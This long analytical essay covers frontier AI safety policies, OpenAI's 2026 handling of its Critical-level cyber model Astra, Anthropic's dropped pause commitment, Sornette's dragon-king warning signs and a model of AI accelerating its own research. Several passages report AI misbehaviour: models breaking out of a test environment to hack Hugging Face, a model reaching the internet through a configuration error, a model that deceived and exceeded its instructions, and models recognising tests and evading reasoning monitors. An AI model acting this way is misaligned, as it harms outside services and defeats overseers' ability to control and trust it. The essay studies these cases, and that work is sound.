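A frontier safety policy sets out how a company will test its most advanced models and respond to dangerous results. The first appeared in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

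All twelve policies include protections for released models and allow for revisions. Fewer contain the parts of an if-then commitment. Nine define capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. According to METR's lists, only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three.

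Recent laws build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. All of these rules let the company choose the level of ability at which it must act, but they make that choice harder to ignore.

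Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object that private companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, since food and drug makers are not allowed to. One of their examples is Google, which reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a revision might reach the critical level within months. Google therefore sped up its work on protections, which is how a buffer is supposed to work. But Google had set the level, judged whether the model had crossed it and chosen the response, which Newman and colleagues find "chilling".

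### OpenAI's cyber levels, February to September 2026

OpenAI's policy has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

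A model at the High level needs protections against misuse before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what protections would be good enough for the Critical level, and the policy required it to "halt further development" until it had. OpenAI expected to revise the policy before any of its models reached that level.

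OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 6 August, after several days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then introduced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitored Astra's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

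On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and it succeeded against both.

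This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not measure the threshold as OpenAI had written it. The definition refers to flaws of every severity in *many* critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. The policy allows for this because the decision is informed by test scores but also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used this model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed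 as high severity.

Within three months of first using the Critical level, OpenAI had applied it to a product for vetted customers. That didn't necessarily breach the policy, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate protections. But it is doubtful that OpenAI followed this instruction exactly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until safeguards were in place, which is less than halting it. OpenAI had also expected to finish revising the policy before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

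### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

OpenAI tightened its controls in August before it knew that Astra was at the Critical level. Anthropic had acted on similar grounds in May 2025, when it adopted protections called ASL-3 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

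Companies act this early partly because tests can miss abilities that a model already has. OpenAI therefore treats any single set of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that waited for proof that a model was dangerous might not get it until an attack happened.

Thresholds therefore depend on judgment as well as measurement. Once a model passes the easy tests, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. How long the doubt lasts probably depends on the danger. A cyber test can come close to the harmful act, because testers can let a model attack real software on machines they control, but nobody can test a biological weapon that way. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding on cyber capability in 25 days.

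If companies are supposed to act when they cannot rule out a danger, a company with weak tests should act earlier than one with good tests, because it can rule out less. But if its managers treat a lack of alarming results as reassurance, they have an incentive to test badly, since this gives them more time before they act. This makes it more worrying that five of the twelve policies in METR's comparison did not include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing.

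### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Uncertainty about the risk also makes it hard to persuade others to stop. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince outsiders that it is high. He had once expected a single threshold that would come early enough for companies to stop before they imposed serious risk, and late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He now considers that expectation a mistake, which is one of his main reasons for rewriting Anthropic's policy.

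Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, moves away from that commitment and relies more on a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports and steps toward external review. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

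Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached the next thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would do so within two years. He sees no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. A pause by one company would not stop its rivals, and in the grey zone it would probably look like a false alarm.

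Karnofsky also thinks rigid promises can misdirect effort. Anthropic put much of its security work into preventing the theft of model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general. But he believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it got many departments to work towards a goal that some would otherwise have ignored.

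One objection is that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, a worry that Karnofsky considers fair but limited. His first reason is also the most troubling for defenders of thresholds. A promise to stop when protections aren't ready matters only if they aren't ready, so a company that drops the promise because it expects to be unready gives it up in the one case where it would be useful.

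A more radical reply is the *retroactive if-then commitment*. Its supporters ask what a cautious person would have promised in 2020. One plausible promise is to pause if an AI system seemed to deceive its developers or fake agreement with their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so supporters argue that companies should act as if they had made the promise. The companies would pause until safety researchers agreed on the necessary protections and those protections were in place. Supporters don't think borderline cases weaken the argument, because a pause is meant for systems that look potentially dangerous.

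The argument is based on a real problem, because a company that sets thresholds as it goes along can always put the next one above its current model. The European code could even encourage this by requiring a tier that the model has not yet reached. But anyone who now imagines a promise from 2020 can choose exactly the conditions that models later met. Real promises from 2020 might have included abilities that turned out to be harmless.

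It seems fairer to ask why a company moved a threshold. Moving it makes sense if people learn that an ability is less dangerous than they thought. But if the protections turn out to be too expensive or too slow to build, the danger hasn't changed. Karnofsky's argument includes both kinds of reason. The lack of evidence for high biological risk is at least partly the first kind, while the difficulty of keeping out state-backed hackers is entirely the second.

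### What triggered the stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times between July and September 2026. The table lists the main cases and what triggered each one.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or held back | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | An incident, though OpenAI also cited Astra's possible Critical level |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls | A capability threshold |
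| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | An incident and a threshold together |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour tests |

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked them one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release.

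OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible Critical level as reasons for the slowdown. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company linked the two-week pause to the incident alone. Outsiders can't fully separate the two causes, but the first cuts came immediately after the incident, weeks before the finding about Astra.

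The September stop also began with an incident, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that the model was in training at the time and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Both incidents happened before the models had reached any deployment gate. The July incident also shows that the testing required by a threshold policy can be dangerous. OpenAI's policy calls for tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because testers want to know what it could do for an attacker who got past the refusals. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the July incident, but some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had weaker safeguards than those products. Before July, it had not monitored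 every training run and test in which a model used tools.

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for yet another reason. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model did poorly on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

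A capability threshold alone could not explain that decision, since OpenAI released Critical-level models both before and after it, but the threshold may have contributed. Under OpenAI's policy, a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before releasing a model above a threshold, and evidence that the model follows instructions counts as a safeguard. On that reading, the behaviour tests decided the case, but they mattered because the model had crossed the threshold.

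In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a system that relies less on a single threshold. Models must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from training to internal use to release, and frontier training runs without live internet access. Anthropic delayed a stage of training to strengthen security, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays interviews by Axios. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt.

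Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that such policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how different organisations should respond together when it fails. The July incident fits this criticism well, because it harmed outsiders who had no role in OpenAI's thresholds. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators file their planned responses to possible crises, so that a public authority can look for gaps.

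### How the four premises fared

The premise of limited growth held up best in OpenAI's case. The company reached the High level about six months before it began to doubt that Astra was below Critical, so the lower level gave roughly the 180 days of warning that the earlier example assumed for building protections. But this is only one case, and OpenAI defined both levels itself. It also described Astra as a significant increase over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the next increase could easily be larger.

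Tests measured cyberattack capabilities well enough to trigger protections before release, but left the biological risk unresolved. Tests of behaviour may also become less reliable. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, a company could miss the kind of problem that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

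The record on promises is mixed. OpenAI delayed its research and used computing power for monitoring equal to about 20% of what it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI kept working on Astra under conditions it chose itself, and Anthropic gave up the stricter promise before it had to keep it. Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not make such decisions alone. Under the policy, OpenAI's leaders may reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees them.

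The premise that protections would be ready held up worst. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, but it does show why refusals can't be the main protection.

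Protections against the model's own actions also looked better in tests than in practice. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place, but a research model still got onto the internet 23 days later.

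Most of the evidence for these judgements comes from the companies. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, that its safeguards were sufficient, and that training could resume. Karnofsky led the revision of the Anthropic policy he describes. Some evidence comes from outside organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes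 when they published their findings on 22 October.

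## Whether dragon kings give usable warning

Capability thresholds track what AI models can do. Someone who expects a dragon king would rather watch the amplifying mechanism, because they assume it produces symptoms before it does damage. The evidence for that assumption comes mainly from systems other than AI, such as brains, materials and stock markets.

### Coupling and heterogeneity

Sornette treats many of these systems as collections of *threshold oscillators*, parts that build up strain slowly, release it suddenly at some limit, and start again. Geological faults and neurons do this. A release adds strain to neighbouring parts and may push some of them over their own limits.

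How far a release of strain spreads depends on *coupling* (how strongly the parts affect one another) and *heterogeneity* (how much they differ). When coupling is weak or the parts differ greatly, most releases die out quickly and a few spread far. Their sizes follow a power law, and the large ones come without warning. When coupling is strong and the parts are similar, they synchronize, like the male fireflies in Thailand that flash together. The system then releases its strain at fairly regular intervals, in events too large to fit the power law.

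Sornette and Ouillon describe a simulation by Sachs and colleagues in which blocks joined by springs slide over a surface. With soft springs, the sizes of the slips follow a power law. With stiff springs, there are also slips that move every block at once. Extrapolating from the soft springs would miss these, but measuring the springs' stiffness could show the danger growing.

Osorio and colleagues could adjust the coupling between neurons in their rats, which nobody can do with faults in the Earth's crust. The seizure drug makes neurons excite one another more strongly, so the dose served as a proxy for coupling. As the theory predicted, only the high doses produced seizures too large to fit the power law, and those rats' seizures also tended to recur at regular intervals.

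This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the researchers varied coupling and not heterogeneity. It is weaker evidence that dragon kings give usable warning. The researchers knew how strong the coupling was because they had chosen the dose. Their results also describe the pattern across many seizures and don't predict when the next one will come.

Researchers disagree about whether the largest earthquakes form a separate class at all. Some find more large earthquakes on individual faults than the number of smaller ones would predict. Others reply that this excess disappears when they analyze the data without dividing it by fault.

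### Critical slowing down

*Critical slowing down* means that a system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. Similarly, a marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge, but it takes longer in a shallower bowl and doesn't come back on a flat plate.

An equation that Sornette and Osorio use for sudden bursts of activity, for example among neurons, shows why:

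$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \chi\left(\mu S + 2\beta S^3 - S^5\right)$$

*S* is the level of activity, χ sets the speed and β is a positive constant. The control variable μ is negative while the quiet state is stable, and the tipping point is at zero. When *S* is small, its third and fifth powers are negligible, which leaves

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \approx \chi\mu S$$

A small disturbance therefore fades exponentially, at a rate proportional to the distance from the tipping point. Halving the distance doubles the recovery time.

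In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) lists rising correlations and growing fluctuations as two more signs of an approaching transition. Slow recovery can produce both. Suppose a system keeps a fraction *a* of each disturbance from one day to the next and receives a new random shock every day. The correlation between successive days is then *a*, and the system's variance is the variance of the shocks divided by $1-a^2$. Both increase as recovery slows and *a* approaches 1.

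| Share of a disturbance left after a day | Days until half of it has faded | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 69 | 50 |

An observer could notice these changes without knowing where the tipping point is. But they couldn't predict when the system would reach it unless they also knew how fast the control variable was moving.

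A system can also tip without slowing down first. In the equation, the quiet state is stable only against small disturbances. Near the tipping point, a disturbance larger than about $\sqrt{|\mu|/2\beta}$ grows until the system settles at a high level of activity. For example, fertiliser could turn a clear lake permanently green. If the fertiliser seeps in over decades, the lake may take longer to clear after each storm, and a biologist could notice. If a sewage tank bursts, the lake may turn green in a week, even though it recovered normally from the last storm.

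Indicators can also give false alarms. Fluctuations grow when shocks get bigger, even if the system recovers as quickly as before, so a year of large shocks could look like an approaching collapse. False alarms are a bigger problem when crashes are rare. Suppose that an indicator goes off before 90% of crashes and in 5% of the half-years without one, and that a crash comes in 2% of half-years. Over 1,000 half-years, it would signal 18 of 20 crashes but raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

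It isn't even clear whether warning signs should rise or fall before an extreme event. In the same essay, Sornette writes that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 followed accelerating growth and often stable or decreasing volatility. An analyst waiting for larger fluctuations might have been reassured by the calm market.

### Cracks in pressure tanks

The most convincing success is in engineering. Sornette describes tests on carbon-composite rocket pressure tanks. Engineers steadily raise the stress on a tank and record the sound of its cracks. Existing damage speeds up further damage, so the sound energy comes in bursts that accelerate towards the final rupture. He reported in 2009 that the European aerospace industry routinely used this method to judge how reliable such structures were.

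The conditions for a usable warning are unusually good because the engineers control the stress, can listen continuously, and can test more tanks of the same kind. They can also stop adding stress when the warning comes, so their response time is presumably very short.

### A model of market crashes

About 99% of the Nasdaq's drawdowns over 20 years fit one distribution, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that the rest belong to it. But an analyst can identify one of these exceptional drawdowns by its size only after it has happened. Across many markets, Johansen and Sornette found that two-thirds of the exceptional drawdowns were crashes that followed large bubbles, while the other third lacked this warning sign.

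Their theory of bubbles treats imitation among traders as the coupling. As imitation grows stronger, a crash becomes more likely, and investors stay in the market only if prices rise fast enough to compensate them for the risk. If a crash would wipe out 25% of the price and its chance on any day is 0.1%, they need an extra gain of 0.025% a day. If the chance rises to 1%, they need 0.25%. An approaching crash should therefore show up as growth that keeps speeding up. The model writes the price *P* at time *t* as

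$$\ln P = A + B|t-t_c|^{\alpha} + C|t-t_c|^{\alpha}\cos\left(\omega\ln|t-t_c|+\phi\right)$$

Here $t_c$ is the most likely end of the bubble. The second term gives faster-than-exponential growth, and the third adds waves that come closer together as $t_c$ approaches. Analysts call this a log-periodic power law. To use it, they fit seven numbers to the price data.

Laloux, Potters and colleagues objected in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* that seven numbers are too many to fit to such noisy data and so few crashes. They checked the waves on the S&P 500, an American share index. The gaps between its major lows from 1994 were 403, 182 and 97 days, which suggested a next gap of about 48 days. It was 44, and the low came with the market fall of October 1997. But the pattern also required another low about 20 days later, which did not occur.

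Laloux and colleagues also disclosed a failed forecast. In May 1995, one of them bought $1 million of options that would pay off if Japanese government bonds crashed at the end of the month, as a log-periodic analysis had predicted, but the bonds didn't crash.

Sornette's group replied in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that it had searched about 100,000 years of artificial trading data and found essentially no such patterns. The waves are therefore less likely to be pure noise, although the artificial data came from only one standard model of trading. The search doesn't show how often real markets produce the pattern and then don't crash. Later, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen defended the method against another critic but conceded that the problem was "still in its infancy".

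An independent study, *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), applied the model to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. It counted 11 crashes, defined as falls of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak. For only seven of them were the fitted values in the range that is supposed to signal a crash, though the model could have predicted the fall that began in late 2007.

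The same study rejects the explanation behind the model. If investors need compensation for the risk of a crash, the expected price must always rise during a bubble, yet in 18 of 30 published cases the fitted curve sometimes fell. Johansen and Sornette had also moved the starting date of the bubble for four of the eight Hong Kong crashes they studied. Choosing that date would be much harder in real time, because the price might still drop further.

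According to the Hang Seng study, Graf v. Bothmer and Meister forced the curve to rise, as the theory requires, for the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. The model then predicted a crash within a year in only 65 of the 229 periods that preceded one.

False alarms are harder to count, partly because researchers don't always look for them. *Exploring the Endogenous Nature of Meme Stocks* (2021) applied a version of the model to Tesla, GameStop and two other shares. The indicator signalled bubbles more often than they occurred, and the analysis then concentrated on the correct signals.

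Supporters can also make too many allowances for the model. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) counts the COVID crash of 2020 among its successes. Sornette would say that almost any disturbance can bring down an unstable market. That may be true, but if a crash with such an obvious outside cause counts in the model's favour, it is hard to say what would count against it.

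### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In October 2007, Sornette told investors at a conference in Stockholm that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. They thought this impossible because they were sure the Chinese government would protect the market until the Beijing Olympics. About a month later, the index fell by 20%. The warning was sound, if a little late, but it gave no usable lead time to anyone who dismissed it.

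A forecaster can choose which successes to mention, however, so his group at ETH Zurich devised a fairer test. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) set out to test whether they could recognise bubbles before they ended, and whether they could date the endings better than chance. They kept each forecast secret for about six months but published a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. They also promised to reveal every forecast, including the failures.

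The first round covered four assets. The group counted its forecasts for Brazil's share index and gold as successes. A European bond index had stopped growing rapidly a month or two before the forecast, and the result for cotton was unclear.

The details make the two successes less impressive. Brazil's largest fall, of 11%, happened about two weeks after the forecast period ended, and the group counted the case because growth had stalled earlier. For gold, the group gave a 90% chance that the bubble would end within a period of almost eleven months. The group also admitted that it had not defined success precisely in advance.

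In the second round, in May 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) gave end dates for four more bubbles, this time with 90% periods lasting 67 to 116 days. Shorter periods make a better test because an ordinary market dip is less likely to fall inside them by luck.

The third round was the largest. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified 27 bubbles and forecast when 25 of them would end. Afterwards they marked the forecasts 1, 0 or −1, and called these marks "somewhat subjective". Of the 25 end-date forecasts, 15 got 1, five got 0, three got −1, and two (copper and sugar) have no mark.

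At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data the group used, so the forecasts weren't separate tests, and one worldwide fall probably accounts for most of the 15 good marks. Among the assets unaffected by it, the forecast for F5 Networks got a mark of 1, while those for Starbucks, United Rentals and Jakarta's share index did not. The marks also don't show how often similar corrections hit the thousands of assets the group scanned but did not select, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the forecasts beat chance.

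The experiment also provides little evidence about dragon kings, because the theory is about great crashes and the group aimed at moderate bubbles. That choice was sensible, since great bubbles end only once or twice a decade and collecting enough of them would take longer than an academic career.

### Diagnosis, prophecy and the motorcyclist

The Zurich group compared recognising a bubble to diagnosing cancer, and predicting when it will end to forecasting how long the patient will live. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette argues that prediction should be diagnosis rather than prophecy. A good doctor, he says, can't name the day someone will fall ill but recognises the symptoms and risk factors that call for treatment.

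This claim is more modest and more plausible, and it may be enough for a government that only has to know when to slow down. But a diagnosis without a date is harder to prove wrong, because a patient who is still healthy may fall ill later. Doctors can check their diagnoses because they see many patients with the same disease.

Sornette thinks good risk management depends far more on steering than on protection. He compares it to riding a motorcycle on a mountain road, where the rider stays alive by watching the road and constantly correcting course. A helmet, gloves and protective clothing are for the moment of impact, and if he has to rely on them, Sornette says, "the essential has already failed and I am dead."

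That ranking rests on the assumption that the rider can see the danger in time, and whether dragon kings give such warning is the point in dispute. Though right for a visible bend, the ranking is less obviously right for a patch of oil just beyond it, and many riders have survived a crash because they wore a helmet.

Another of Sornette's arguments for steering is that people often have the warning and fail to pass it on. He and Dmitry Chernov studied more than 500 disasters and found that organisations had repeatedly concealed or ignored information about risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its seals increased sharply in the cold, but managers launched it at 2 °C.

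The *Challenger* case shows that better communication can turn a sign into a usable warning. But a collection of disasters can't show how reliable such signs are, because it leaves out the launches that went well even though an engineer had been equally worried.

### When to trust a warning sign

What separates the pressure tanks from the stock market is probably not how strong the feedback is. Three other conditions seem to matter more.

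1. *There are repeated past cases.* Observers need them to learn which sign comes before a failure and how often it appears without one. Engineers can break another tank, but economists have to wait years for another great crash. A theory can suggest which sign to look for, but volatility before crashes shows how uncertain that can be.

2. *Observers know the control variable and can measure it.* For the tanks it is stress, and for the rats it was the dose. In the crash model it is the strength of imitation among traders, which analysts infer from the same prices they are trying to predict. Johansen and his co-authors assumed that it rises smoothly to the critical level, and according to the Hang Seng study they gave no justification for this. If it jumps instead, there may be no slowing down to observe.

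3. *Measurements are frequent.* A change in recovery time or correlation is visible only in a long series of readings. A year contains about 250 daily share prices but only four quarterly tests, and four points can easily look like a trend by accident. The readings also have to reach someone who can act on them before the harm occurs.

Markets have frequent measurements and some past cases but no direct measure of the control variable, which is consistent with the mixed record of warnings there. A new kind of catastrophe would, by definition, have no past cases. Monitoring for one might still be worthwhile if it is cheap and false alarms do little harm, but nobody could know its error rate beforehand.

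### Sornette's three dragon kings of AI

Sornette sees three dragon kings in AI, one more than in the dot-com boom, according to an interview that the business writer Peter Hinssen recounts in *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*.

The first is a market crash. Investors have paid for data centres and models faster than anyone can find uses for them, and Sornette is certain that a serious crash is close, though he won't name a date. He calls AI a *social bubble*, meaning one that forms around a real technology, unlike the American housing bubble that ended in 2008.

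The second is the payoff, when people find uses for what companies built during the bubble. The dot-com boom left so much fibre-optic cable that the world at first needed only 5% of it, and Google and Amazon later used the surplus to grow. Sornette expects AI's payoff to take one or two decades.

The third is a change in humanity's place once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet. He expects a "singularity" around 2050, give or take twenty years, but sees it as an acceleration, not a catastrophe.

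Sornette's evidence supports these forecasts very unevenly. He can base the crash forecast on earlier bubbles and daily prices, but he is more confident than his method justifies. In 2009 he stressed that the method predicts the end of a bubble, which can be a plateau or a slow decline rather than a crash. The payoff forecast has a few precedents, such as the railways. The third forecast has none, and Sornette says that no earlier bubble produced anything like it.

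The inventor of the term "dragon king" does not use it to predict an AI disaster, and his work on markets and materials gives no direct reason to think that such a disaster would come with a warning. People who hope to detect a runaway feedback loop in AI research would have to show that they can measure the loop itself, without earlier examples to learn from.

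## Monitoring the feedback loop in AI research

If the danger is a feedback loop in AI research, someone must measure how strongly AI is speeding up the development of better AI, and someone must have the authority to slow that research when the loop becomes too strong.

AI models write code, run experiments and find bugs for the researchers who build the next models. If the next models are better at this work, they help more. The importance of this feedback loop depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and by how much.

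### Why capability scores give a late warning

Let *A* be the level of AI capability. A minimal model of the loop is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+b}$$

Here *c* sets the starting pace and *b* is the strength of the loop. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If *b* is above zero, each doubling of *A* also multiplies the growth rate by $2^b$, so the doublings come faster and faster. Starting from a level $A_0$, capability then runs to infinity at time

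$$t^* = \frac{1}{b\,c\,A_0^{\,b}}$$

Nothing real becomes infinite, so this date only marks when the model must have broken down, because something it leaves out has taken over.

Suppose $A_0$ is 1, *c* is 0.693 a year and *b* is 0.5. Capability would double every year without the feedback loop. With the loop, the limit comes at 2.9 years.

| Years | Plain doubling | With the loop | Growth rate with the loop (start = 1) |
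|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.34 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 4.34 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 5.66 | 56 | 7.5 |

After a year the two curves differ by only 17%. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than double it. With errors of that size, an observer could hardly tell the curves apart until they differed by a factor of two. They reach that gap after about 1.8 years, which leaves 1.1 years before the limit.

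Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the observer knew that plain growth would double capability every year. An observer who didn't know this could fit the first year's results with an ordinary exponential that doubles every ten months. They would then expect capability to reach 5.5 after two years, when it would actually reach 10.6.

In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing power. Todd warned that one encouraging result was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it.

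The growth rate is a more sensitive sign than the level. In the example, it has risen by 53% after a year. In this model, the growth rate has doubled when exactly half the time to the limit has passed, whatever the value of *b*. More generally, if the growth rate is *g* times its value when the loop began, the time left is the time elapsed divided by *g* − 1.

Calculating a growth rate from capability scores requires many accurate scores. The alternative is to measure inside AI companies how much more research gets done because of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for this on the grounds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

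### What could slow the loop

In practice, the chips and time needed to run experiments limit the feedback loop. An AI agent can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but extra ideas are worth little without spare chips to test them on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

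Work that AI can't do also limits the feedback loop. Suppose that training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. Progress on the step AI can improve would look like a runaway for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In the simple model, *b* starts above zero and then falls.

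*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. METR looked for a similar pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, with each 1% taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The test covers one small model and a narrow kind of research, but outsiders can repeat it without access to company secrets.

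Some limits on the feedback loop may ease, because better models bring in revenue that pays for chips and data for the next ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but that it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

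### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for AI that builds its successor with no human help, or for growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask instead about a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI alone is enough to speed up progress even if the companies stop adding researchers and computing power. In the simple model, this means *b* is above zero.

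They measure the loop through *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when training needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

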